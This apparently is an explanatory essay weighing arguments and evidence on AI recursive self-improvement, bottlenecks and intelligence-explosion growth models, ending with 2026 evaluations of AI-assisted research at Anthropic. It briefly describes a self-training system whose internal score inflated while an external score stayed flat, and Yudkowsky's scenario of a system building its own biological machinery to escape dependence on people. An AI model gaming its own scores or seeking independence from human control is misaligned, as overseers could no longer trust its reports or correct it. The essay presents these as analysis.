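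In this ranking, the most reliable verifiers cover the fewest tasks, which makes it harder to argue that self-improvement will spread to everything. A proof checker can't assess a business plan, and although a model can produce an assessment of anything, its assessments are less reliable.

Even a perfect proof checker can't establish whether a theorem was worth proving. Choosing a research question partly involves judging proposals, an ability researchers can test. Chen and colleagues mention a study in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated. All the models overestimated how sound the proposals were. But someone also has to come up with the question and notice when it has stopped being interesting. A system could keep improving its scores on a question that no longer mattered, and nothing inside its loop would reveal the problem.

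Some researchers have responded by letting the verifier improve along with the system. Like a student marking her own exams, the verifier might become stricter or more lenient as it learns, and its scores alone won't show which. One automated system that spent weeks training another model detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while an external score stayed the same, and it stopped treating a high internal score as a good sign. It needed the external score to discover the problem.

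### Machines that change themselves only with proof

A system that rewrites its own code needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict test in 2003. His Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, software, surroundings and goal. It searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search, and it makes the change only if it finds one. The rewrite can affect any part of the machine, including the part that searches for proofs.

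The verifier is a proof checker, and the designer supplies both the checker and the axioms. The machine only needs proofs about particular rewrites, so the undecidability theorem discussed earlier isn't an obstacle. But the proofs are only as reliable as the axioms. To prove that a rewrite would reduce its errors next month, a spam filter would need an axiom about next month's mail, which no logic could supply, for the reason Hume gave. Many useful changes may also have no proof, or none that the machine could find in a reasonable time.

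Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2013) took a more practical approach in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their system learns small models of itself and its surroundings, keeps the ones that perform well and drops the rest. Its designers supply its goals and a small "seed" of initial code and knowledge. A prototype learned to take part in spoken dialogue by watching people.

Experience is the verifier in this design, but the designers decide what counts as success. The system can't rewrite the part that manages its motivations, since it might then escape the designers' limits. Nivel and colleagues also explicitly assume that the system will always have too little knowledge and too few resources to behave perfectly, and that its surroundings have regularities that last long enough for it to observe. This self-improvement project assumes only the weak form of the independence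 premise.

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 also replaces proof with testing. It is a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run programs. The agent rewrites this software, tests the new version on programming benchmarks and adds it to an archive. Later rewrites can start from any version in the archive, so an unpromising version may still lead to a good one. Its success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

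People supplied the benchmarks, including the tests that decide whether a solution works. The language model never changed, and the improvement came from better tools for using it, some of which an engineer might have thought of. This is real self-improvement, because the software that got better at coding also did the next rewrite. But the process can only find changes that raise scores on those benchmarks, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified later showed that such tests can contain many mistakes.

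### How much can testing guarantee?

Testing has a statistical limit that proof avoids. With 10,000 held-back messages, the margin of error for a single spam filter is about 1.2 percentage points. If a machine tries a million rewrites and keeps the best, some will score well by luck, so the margin rises to about 2.9 points. If it can choose any program up to 10,000 bits long, the margin is about 59 points, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

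A system that keeps enlarging the range of programs it can turn into therefore needs more and more fresh test data to keep the same guarantee. A system can still do well without the guarantee, as neural networks often do on new cases despite containing far more than 10,000 bits. But it would also need new cases to find out whether it does. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choosing the best training examples also requires a reliable way to measure the results, which systems that work on their own often lack.

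Chen and colleagues also describe a result from the theory of computation that limits self-improvement. Under its assumptions, a program that revises itself finitely many times without outside help can't move up to a more powerful class of computation. A program that rewrites itself is still a program, so it can't solve problems that no program can solve. But we can't infer from this how good the best program would be at engineering or persuasion, because an ordinary computer could presumably run that program too.

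Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind offers the most optimistic theory in the survey. He argues that a closed system could master any skill if three conditions hold: its feedback is informative and matches what we want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. He suggests the system could get the feedback and experience by playing games in language. But if the skill is predicting next year's spam, someone outside would have to keep supplying the feedback, and the system would no longer be closed. His argument is more persuasive for mathematics, where the axioms determine what follows from them.

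### Roitblat's list and Salvaggio's question

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues that current models owe most of their success to people, which he calls "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 things that people contribute to a generative model, including the training data, the network design, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists only one contribution by the machine, which is adjusting the parameters.

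The length of the lists is not very informative, because a model learns almost everything it knows by adjusting its parameters. AlphaZero's designers chose its network and gave it the rules, but it had to discover how to play well. Machines can also take over items on the first list. Absolute Zero chooses its own problems, and the Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own tools.

Roitblat has a stronger argument about how people prepare problems for machines. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. A program can try one arrangement after another, but each failure reveals little about the next arrangement. It can't be done, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Someone who notices this has solved the problem for larger boards as well, but until they notice it, they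 have no way to tell whether they are getting closer.

Roitblat argues that models can repeat such insights from their training data but can't have new ones unless people build in the right approach. That seems too strong. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch, which produced new mathematical constructions by having a language model propose programs and an automatic evaluator score them. But people had chosen the problem and written the evaluator, so they had done part of the work Roitblat has in mind.

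Salvaggio connects his question about the "self" to the survey's thesis. Something has to produce the signal that guides improvement, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful. He compares a system that does neither to a microphone in front of its own speaker, which turns any sound into a howl. He also notes that the AI agents in a swarm are usually copies of one model, so they may not provide the variety the process needs.

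The comparison fits model collapse well, but not AlphaZero, a single program that improved by playing against itself because wins and losses corrected it. Copies of one model can also help each other if they try different things and an independent test picks the best. But having the copies vote won't remove a blind spot they all share.

Wherever one draws the boundary of the "self" in answering Salvaggio's question, all three systems depend on something that somebody else provided. AlphaZero changed its network but not the rules of chess. Absolute Zero changes its model but not the software that runs the code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine changes its tools but not the benchmarks.

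### Would experiments on the world help?

A system that ran its own experiments would no longer be in a closed loop. Zenil says a system can keep learning by searching more deeply through what it already has or by making new observations. Scientists do both, but only new observations add information about the world. He also points out that this information doesn't have to come from people. A sensor reading or a failed experiment can correct a system just as well as human text, while another billion web pages may add almost nothing if they repeat what the system already knows.

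Experiments can also answer questions that observations alone can't. Suppose patients who take a drug recover more often than those who don't. The drug may work, or doctors may be giving it mainly to healthier patients. Both explanations could fit the records equally well, no matter how many records there are. Giving the drug to patients at random would help distinguish between the two explanations.

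Experiments could supply much of what closed loops lack, but they don't remove the need for judgement. The rules of chess define a win, but a scientist studying an unfamiliar process has to decide what to measure, which instruments to build and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a sensor fault. Zenil thinks a system that improved without a fixed goal would have to help design the tests of its own ideas.

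A simulation takes fewer resources to produce results, but it can only show the consequences of what its makers put into it. This limit matters less for research on learning programs, because they already run on a computer. A machine can train two programs, observe how they actually behave, and compare them. It still needs outside data to find out whether the better one also does better on next month's mail.

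Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments a system needs, but not to zero. An experiment with two possible results provides at most one bit of information on average. Picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes about 20 bits, so a system needs about 20 experiments even if it chooses them perfectly. If it chooses badly, so that each experiment has a 99% chance of giving the expected result, it gets only about 0.08 bits from each and needs about 250. A more intelligent system could therefore learn the same thing from less than a tenth as many experiments.

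## Does removing one limit always create another?

When a system gets better at thinking, it spends a larger share of its time waiting for experiments. If somebody speeds up the experiments, the supply of chips or electricity may hold it back instead. Chollet made a general argument from this pattern in his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. His central claim, quoted in Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI, is that even if one part of a system can improve itself recursively, other parts "will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks", holding back the whole system however fast the rest runs.

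Chollet repeated the argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*. He thinks intelligence depends on a body and an environment as well as a brain, so he expects that improving the brain alone will stop making a difference quite soon. He doubts that brainpower limits very clever people even today. Einstein was a genius, but he also met a big problem at the right time and might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

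Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement exists. His example is science, which produces better computers and instruments that then speed up science. But he says that science uses exponentially more resources to make linear progress. He regards the growing numbers of papers and patents as signs of how many people work in science, not of how much they discover. As evidence that progress is linear, he cites Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. By their ratings, significant discoveries arrived at a roughly constant rate in physics, biology and medicine.

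If that is right, a system can improve itself for a long time without an intelligence explosion. Steady improvement wouldn't mean the system is near a limit, since a constant rate of discovery took people from horse-drawn carts to spacecraft in about a century.

### Rising and converging ceilings

The claim that removing one bottleneck always creates another could mean three different things:

- Some limit always remains. This is true of any finite system, since a system with no bottleneck at all would work infinitely fast.
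- Each new limit lies higher than the last. If the successive ceilings on a system's ability are 2, 4, 8 and 16, there is always another limit, but the system doubles its ability each time. Ten removals take the ceiling from 2 to 2,048.
- The ceilings converge. If they are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, each removal adds half as much as the one before, and the system never gets past 4.

Chollet's remark that "there's a new bottleneck that arises" is true in all of these cases. To refute the expectation of very large self-improvement, he would need to show that the ceilings converge at a fairly low level. Ceilings that converged at a thousand times human ability would rule out unbounded self-improvement but still allow an alarming amount of improvement.

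Some systems do improve by smaller and smaller amounts until they reach a limit. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more it would stop improving, roughly a quarter faster than it began. It stops because it can only find quicker ways to do one fixed job. A system that could also change its methods and its hardware would have more room to improve.

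### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and programming and 20 running experiments. If a machine does the 80 days' work instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it runs 5 times faster. In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes instant, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Thorstad applies this to algorithms. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. He argues that a single step that is hard to improve is enough to slow self-improvement. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power stations, and it isn't plausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

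The formula doesn't determine what happens next. If the laboratory then makes 80% of the experiments instant too, the project takes 4 days, which is 25 times faster than at first. Another such round makes it 125 times faster. But if 19 of the 20 days are spent growing cells that can't be made to divide faster, the project can never be more than about 5.3 times faster. We would have to look at the remaining steps to find out whether the ceilings keep rising or converge.

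The calculation also assumes that the laboratory needs the same experiments as before. With much more thinking, it might plan better ones and need fewer of them. A simple formula allows for some of this:

output = 2TE / (T + E)

T is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of experimenting. Both start at 1, so output starts at 1. If E stays at 1, output stays below 2 however large T grows. Raising T to 3 gives an output of 1.5, raising it to 9 gives 1.8, and raising it to 99 gives 1.98.

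The ceiling is always twice E, so a system that can run 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units of experiments has ceilings of 2, 4, 8 and 16. A system that can run only 1, 1.5, 1.75 and then 1.875 units has ceilings of 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Both systems have to wait for experiments at every stage, but the first system's supply of experiments grows faster.

Thinking might also be a better substitute for experiments than this formula allows. If output is instead the square root of T × E, raising T to 10,000 with E fixed at 1 gives an output of 100, and output has no ceiling. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the first formula and 1 in the second. In formulas of this family, a fixed supply of experiments caps output whenever the elasticity is below 1.

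### Can thinking replace computing power?

AI experiments mostly consist of training and testing models, which takes computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concerns a cycle in which AI systems improve AI algorithms without additional hardware. It lists the need for computing power among the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion, because beyond some point faster researchers might make no further progress without more chips.

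Chollet also claimed in his essay that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds this startling. In his reply for MIRI, he imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, and suggests that progress might be only 50 times faster. He guesses that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would make progress at most 5 times faster.

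These figures are guesses, but more cautious ones than one might expect. Yudkowsky accepts that bottlenecks could waste 95% of the speed-up, and the remaining 5% would still fit 50 years of progress into one. By the formula for partial speed-ups, a factor of 50 requires about 98% of the work to be of the kind that gets faster. That is a high share if each experiment takes weeks on a large cluster of chips. Yudkowsky answers that the faster researchers would choose less ambitious experiments that finish sooner.

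Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts a limit on how much intelligence can help. In his model, an agent tests hypotheses one at a time, and each test takes the same time however clever the agent is. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks one at random, which works out with probability r, the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore

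β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose that only 1% of hypotheses are productive. An agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds on about 90% of its tests, and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds on about 11%, so the cleverer agent is about 8 times faster. If half of the hypotheses are productive, it is only about 1.7 times faster, because even the weaker agent often picks a productive hypothesis by chance. The cleverer agent can never be more than 9 times faster, which is the ratio of the two values of β.

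In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly still needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. (The two simulated problems also differed somewhat in difficulty.)

The cap follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agents can't invent a shorter test, run several tests at once or design one test that settles many questions, all of which good scientists try to do. The cap also depends on which agents are compared. An agent with a β of 1 could be up to 1,000 times faster than one with a β of 0.001, and nobody knows where human scientists would fall on this scale. The model is more persuasive about drugs and materials than about software, and Luuk says these bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital domains.

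### Do good ideas run out?

A system with plenty of computing power might still run out of easy discoveries. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so each takes longer to catch. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

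He supports this with figures from several fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. He cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more labour and capital into research.

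This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but the returns diminished slowly compared with how much the chips improved. Doubling every two years for 43 years gives 21.5 doublings, or an improvement of about 3 million times. Research effort rose 18-fold over those doublings, so each one needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the amount of research, as it might if chips could do all the research themselves, the doublings would have come faster and faster.

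Semiconductor research also needs things that chips can't supply. Thorstad notes that a new factory now costs billions of dollars. But this bottleneck is capital, which might be easier to find than ideas.

### When growth becomes explosive

A formula makes the balance between harder problems and more research easier to see. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from a law that many models of self-improvement use, in which ability A grows at a rate proportional to A to the power *p*. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If *p* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If *p* is above 1, growth is explosive, meaning that A in the formula becomes infinite after a finite time.

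Suppose that ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 1 per year. The time it takes to reach higher levels depends enormously on *p*:

| p | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 9,999 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

In every row, ability eventually passes any given level, even when *p* is 0 and growth is linear. Diminishing returns of this kind can rule out an explosion, but they don't make the ceilings converge.

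One model that Forethought discusses describes how the efficiency of AI systems grows once they can do research as well as people can. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because they partly duplicate each other's work. New ideas also become harder to find. Growth is explosive if the extra researchers more than make up for this difficulty, and slower than exponential if they fall short.

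Several sceptics expect a low value of *p*. CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, published an argument that designing machines may be like playing chess, where more computing power brings diminishing gains. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth would be barely faster than linear. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. It says AI models will become central to building their successors, but friction will make the cycle too inefficient to produce an explosion.

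Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The survey measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, but Forethought points out that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by 10, so if a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of winning grow exponentially. Whether progress in chess has been linear or exponential therefore depends on whether it is measured by rating or by odds of winning.

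Thorstad is more convincing when he warns against projecting a growth rate far into the future. He mentions a 1960 model, based on the explosive population growth of earlier centuries, that predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. He thinks that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence that rapid growth will continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and that Chalmers and others haven't supplied it. He doesn't claim that such an explosion is physically impossible.

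### Benthall on data

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for the limits by examining one ability, prediction. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who models the growth of intelligence as the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance".

Benthall lists four ways to make better predictions:

- A system can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
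- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better assumptions. Without data, though, it has no way to tell which assumptions are better.
- It can get better data, but it can't do this by thinking alone, because it has to interact with whatever it wants to learn about.

He concludes that a system can't get far by rewriting its own algorithms and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. This fits what happens in closed training loops.

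Benthall's argument, like Peter Bentley's objection, has less force when applied to a company that can buy chips and run experiments. Benthall's table lists the recalcitrance of data as "unknown" because it depends on the system's surroundings. He shows that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth will be roughly linear instead of exponential. But linear growth has no ceiling, and he calls this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

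Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines a more practical version of the problem. To automate every job, an AI company might need millions of recorded examples of people doing each one, which could take years or decades to collect. The author looked hard for data bottlenecks strong enough to stop progress from accelerating and doubts that any exist, though he expects the need for data to slow progress. That would still leave a long period when only some jobs had the data needed to automate them.

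### Walsh and Yampolskiy

The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in 2016 for converging ceilings. He pointed out that an AI system might improve itself an infinite number of times and still never pass some fixed level, as happens with the ceilings 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains don't always add up to a finite total. His example is the harmonic series:

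1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + ...

Walsh is right that endless improvement can be bounded, but diminishing returns alone don't prove that it will be, as Yampolskiy correctly argues. Each term in a series can be smaller than the one before while the sum still eventually passes any number.

The harmonic series grows without bound, but too slowly to produce an explosion. The sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If each term represented an improvement that took a day, the system would need 34 years to reach 10 and about 750,000 years to reach 20.

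This changes if the improvements also come faster. Suppose the first takes a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter of a day, and so on. Any number of improvements then fits into two days, and even harmonic gains pass every level within that time. So the speed of the cycle can matter more than the size of each gain.

Walsh's main objection was that believers in an intelligence explosion confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of Walsh's six arguments. He answers that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at AI research too, so it would improve itself if improvement were possible. But he concedes that whether it is possible remains speculation.

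### How short can the cycle get?

Ray Solomonoff, who invented the induction procedure that Hall cited, worked out an early example of a cycle that speeds up. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years and that AI systems running on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years.

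Nobody expects ability to become infinite by some date, and Forethought gives a reason why it couldn't. Each round of improvement takes some time, which the paper calls the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so the total stays finite.

Growth can still be fast when there is a minimum generation time. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five would take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each one after that would take a month. Computers would then become 4,096 times faster each year until some other limit stopped them, so removing the infinity would make hardly any difference to people living through it.

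The minimum time for a cycle of improvement depends on what is being improved. Forethought estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades, that improving the main stage of training a model takes months, and that rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest cycles probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. For example, a model that kept redesigning its own tools would still be the same model. This is a good reason to expect gains from any one kind of improvement to level off, but a laboratory could work on several kinds at once.

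Forethought suggests that growth might speed up while machines take over more of the research, continue at a high exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off. The paper also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on what happens at much higher levels of ability. Growth doesn't have to be explosive to be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, a decade's worth of progress would happen each year.

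### Can a smarter system get round a bottleneck?

Yudkowsky's main reply to Chollet on bottlenecks, written for MIRI, is that "smart agents will try to deliberately bypass these bottlenecks and often succeed." He says this is why the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200 and stop growing. Since the economy has kept growing exponentially, he reasons, every necessary input must either have kept up or become unnecessary.

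Fertiliser is a good example of new limits replacing an old one. In the 19th century, European farmers came to depend on nitrates from finite deposits in South America. In the early 20th century, chemists learned to make fertiliser using nitrogen from the air. The new method needed large factories and a great deal of energy, so it had limits too, but they were much higher.

This kind of history refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad notes that at 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. The chemists also needed experiments and industrial equipment to overcome the shortage of nitrates, so their success doesn't show that intelligence alone could have done it.

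Yudkowsky imagines a system so good at designing proteins that it can build its own biological machinery and stop depending on the human economy. Such a system would avoid many ordinary bottlenecks. But it would have to learn how its designs behave in real cells, and it would depend on someone else's laboratory until it had its own.

Chollet also argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky again compares people with chimpanzees and replies that this problem didn't stop people from becoming much smarter. He refers to his discussion of brain size in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he concludes that as human ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years, additional brain tissue became more useful.

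This shows that a large jump in ability was possible between two particular points, but not that the next jump would be equally large. Thorstad makes the same objection to Chalmers, who used the difference between Alan Turing and an average person to argue that small gains in design ability lead to large gains in the machines people design. One comparison, especially from a field's early days, can't establish that the pattern will last.

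Part of the disagreement is about whether the bottlenecks in human research would apply to machines. Thorstad and Chollet both rely on the record of science, which is a record of people working together. Yudkowsky thinks this record partly reflects how badly people combine their efforts. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four chess masters. Each generation of people also has to learn everything from scratch, while a machine can copy what another machine knows.

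These advantages might remove some of the causes of slow progress, but they wouldn't make a drug trial finish sooner or a factory cheaper to build. Better communication could help a great deal if research has slowed mainly because there is now too much knowledge for anyone to master, but it won't help much if the main reason is that the problems are difficult. Thorstad accepts that AI would be good at handling large amounts of knowledge, but he thinks the amount of knowledge explains only a small part of the slowdown.

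### Physical limits

Self-improvement has a final limit somewhere, because a computer contains a finite amount of matter, signals can't travel faster than light, and every operation takes some time and energy. Yampolskiy argues that these limits may be too far away to matter in practice. Yudkowsky also accepts that growth would end when a system ran out of atoms and usable energy, but he calls it a fallacy to conclude that anything bounded is harmless, since a supernova is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

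Expanding into space wouldn't keep growth exponential forever. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at nearly the speed of light can reach a volume that grows with the cube of time. After 1,000 years of spreading, it needs another 260 years to double its volume, and after a million years it needs another 260,000.

More immediate limits could stop the process much earlier. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, according to Thorstad, and packing more of them together makes overheating hard to prevent. But Forethought notes that even a perfect silicon chip might be far less efficient than the laws of physics allow, and that even a perfect neural network might be far from the best way to use a chip. Training data may lack information about some subjects, and an AI's initial design could stop it from improving enough to find a better one. Two systems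 that started with different designs or data might therefore stop improving at very different levels, long before either came near a physical limit.

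## What has AI-assisted AI research shown so far?

AI companies already use their own models for much of their AI research, so there is some evidence about how the self-improvement cycle works in practice. AI agents have become very good at research tasks with a fixed measure of success, but they have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would make a good result.

### Making training code faster

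Anthropic tests its Claude models by asking them to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Running time is easy to measure, so there isn't much room for argument about whether the new program is faster. But Anthropic chose the task and reported the scores itself. The size of a speed-up also depends on how inefficient the original program was, so engineers whose training code is already efficient couldn't expect Claude to make it 52 times faster.

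Agents have done well at other tasks of this type. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions experiments in which agents beat human experts at training small language models efficiently and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping with the later stages of training a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

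Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, with no outside judge. The estimate also measures who directs the work, not how much the work matters. If researchers handed Claude a thousand minor experiments that they would otherwise have skipped, its share could rise a lot with little effect on the next model.

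### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to mark the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't have memorised the findings, and the people marking its work have spent months on the same question.

The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But acceptance depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

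Both papers that Kirgis and colleagues chose were submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 to run the model, plus credits for the chips its experiments needed. It could use the web, hand work to copies of itself and get reviews from other AI tools. Kirgis and colleagues extended the five-day deadline to six days because the agents had submitted drafts that fell short of their own standards.

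The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and produced complete papers. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But they rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' problems began when their first ideas ran into difficulties. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on distribution shift tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

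Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. Both agents could have started again in response, but they only narrowed their claims and added caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections weren't a great surprise. The agents' engineering was a great surprise, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

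Different software or a different model might have done better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests using GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's agent software. The agent found more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, its main experiments were too small, and it made no new contribution. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research.

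Two papers are a very small sample. The markers knew they were reading an AI's work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The original authors had far longer than the agents' six days and used much more computing power, although the agents didn't use all of theirs. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They published the reviews, and the agents' full records for the paper that has since become public, so others can check their interpretation.

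The experiment is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could be excellent research engineers but poor researchers. This matters for Chalmers's second version of the argument, which requires some capacity that amplifies itself. Machines already have a lot of that capacity if it is writing efficient code, but these agents had much less of it if it includes knowing when to abandon an idea. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a company might speed up AI development without automating this kind of research, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on it.

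### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR, the research nonprofit whose estimates of task length came up earlier. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

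METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR had not expected this acceleration. It reasoned that, given diminishing returns and AI's dependence on a growing supply of chips, a clear acceleration would require a remarkable increase in something else. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it is very unsure of this figure.

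The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. That lower figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

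METR says its estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice. Gaining twice as many points a year on such an index also may not mean twice as much progress.

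Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the decision. He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. His concern is reasonable, but the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both unsure how to interpret the evidence.

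### Has AI doubled the pace?

In September 2026, weeks before METR published its report, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The two findings are compatible because METR's figure of 1.9 covers acceleration from every cause. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a twofold acceleration.

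The estimates also use different models:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
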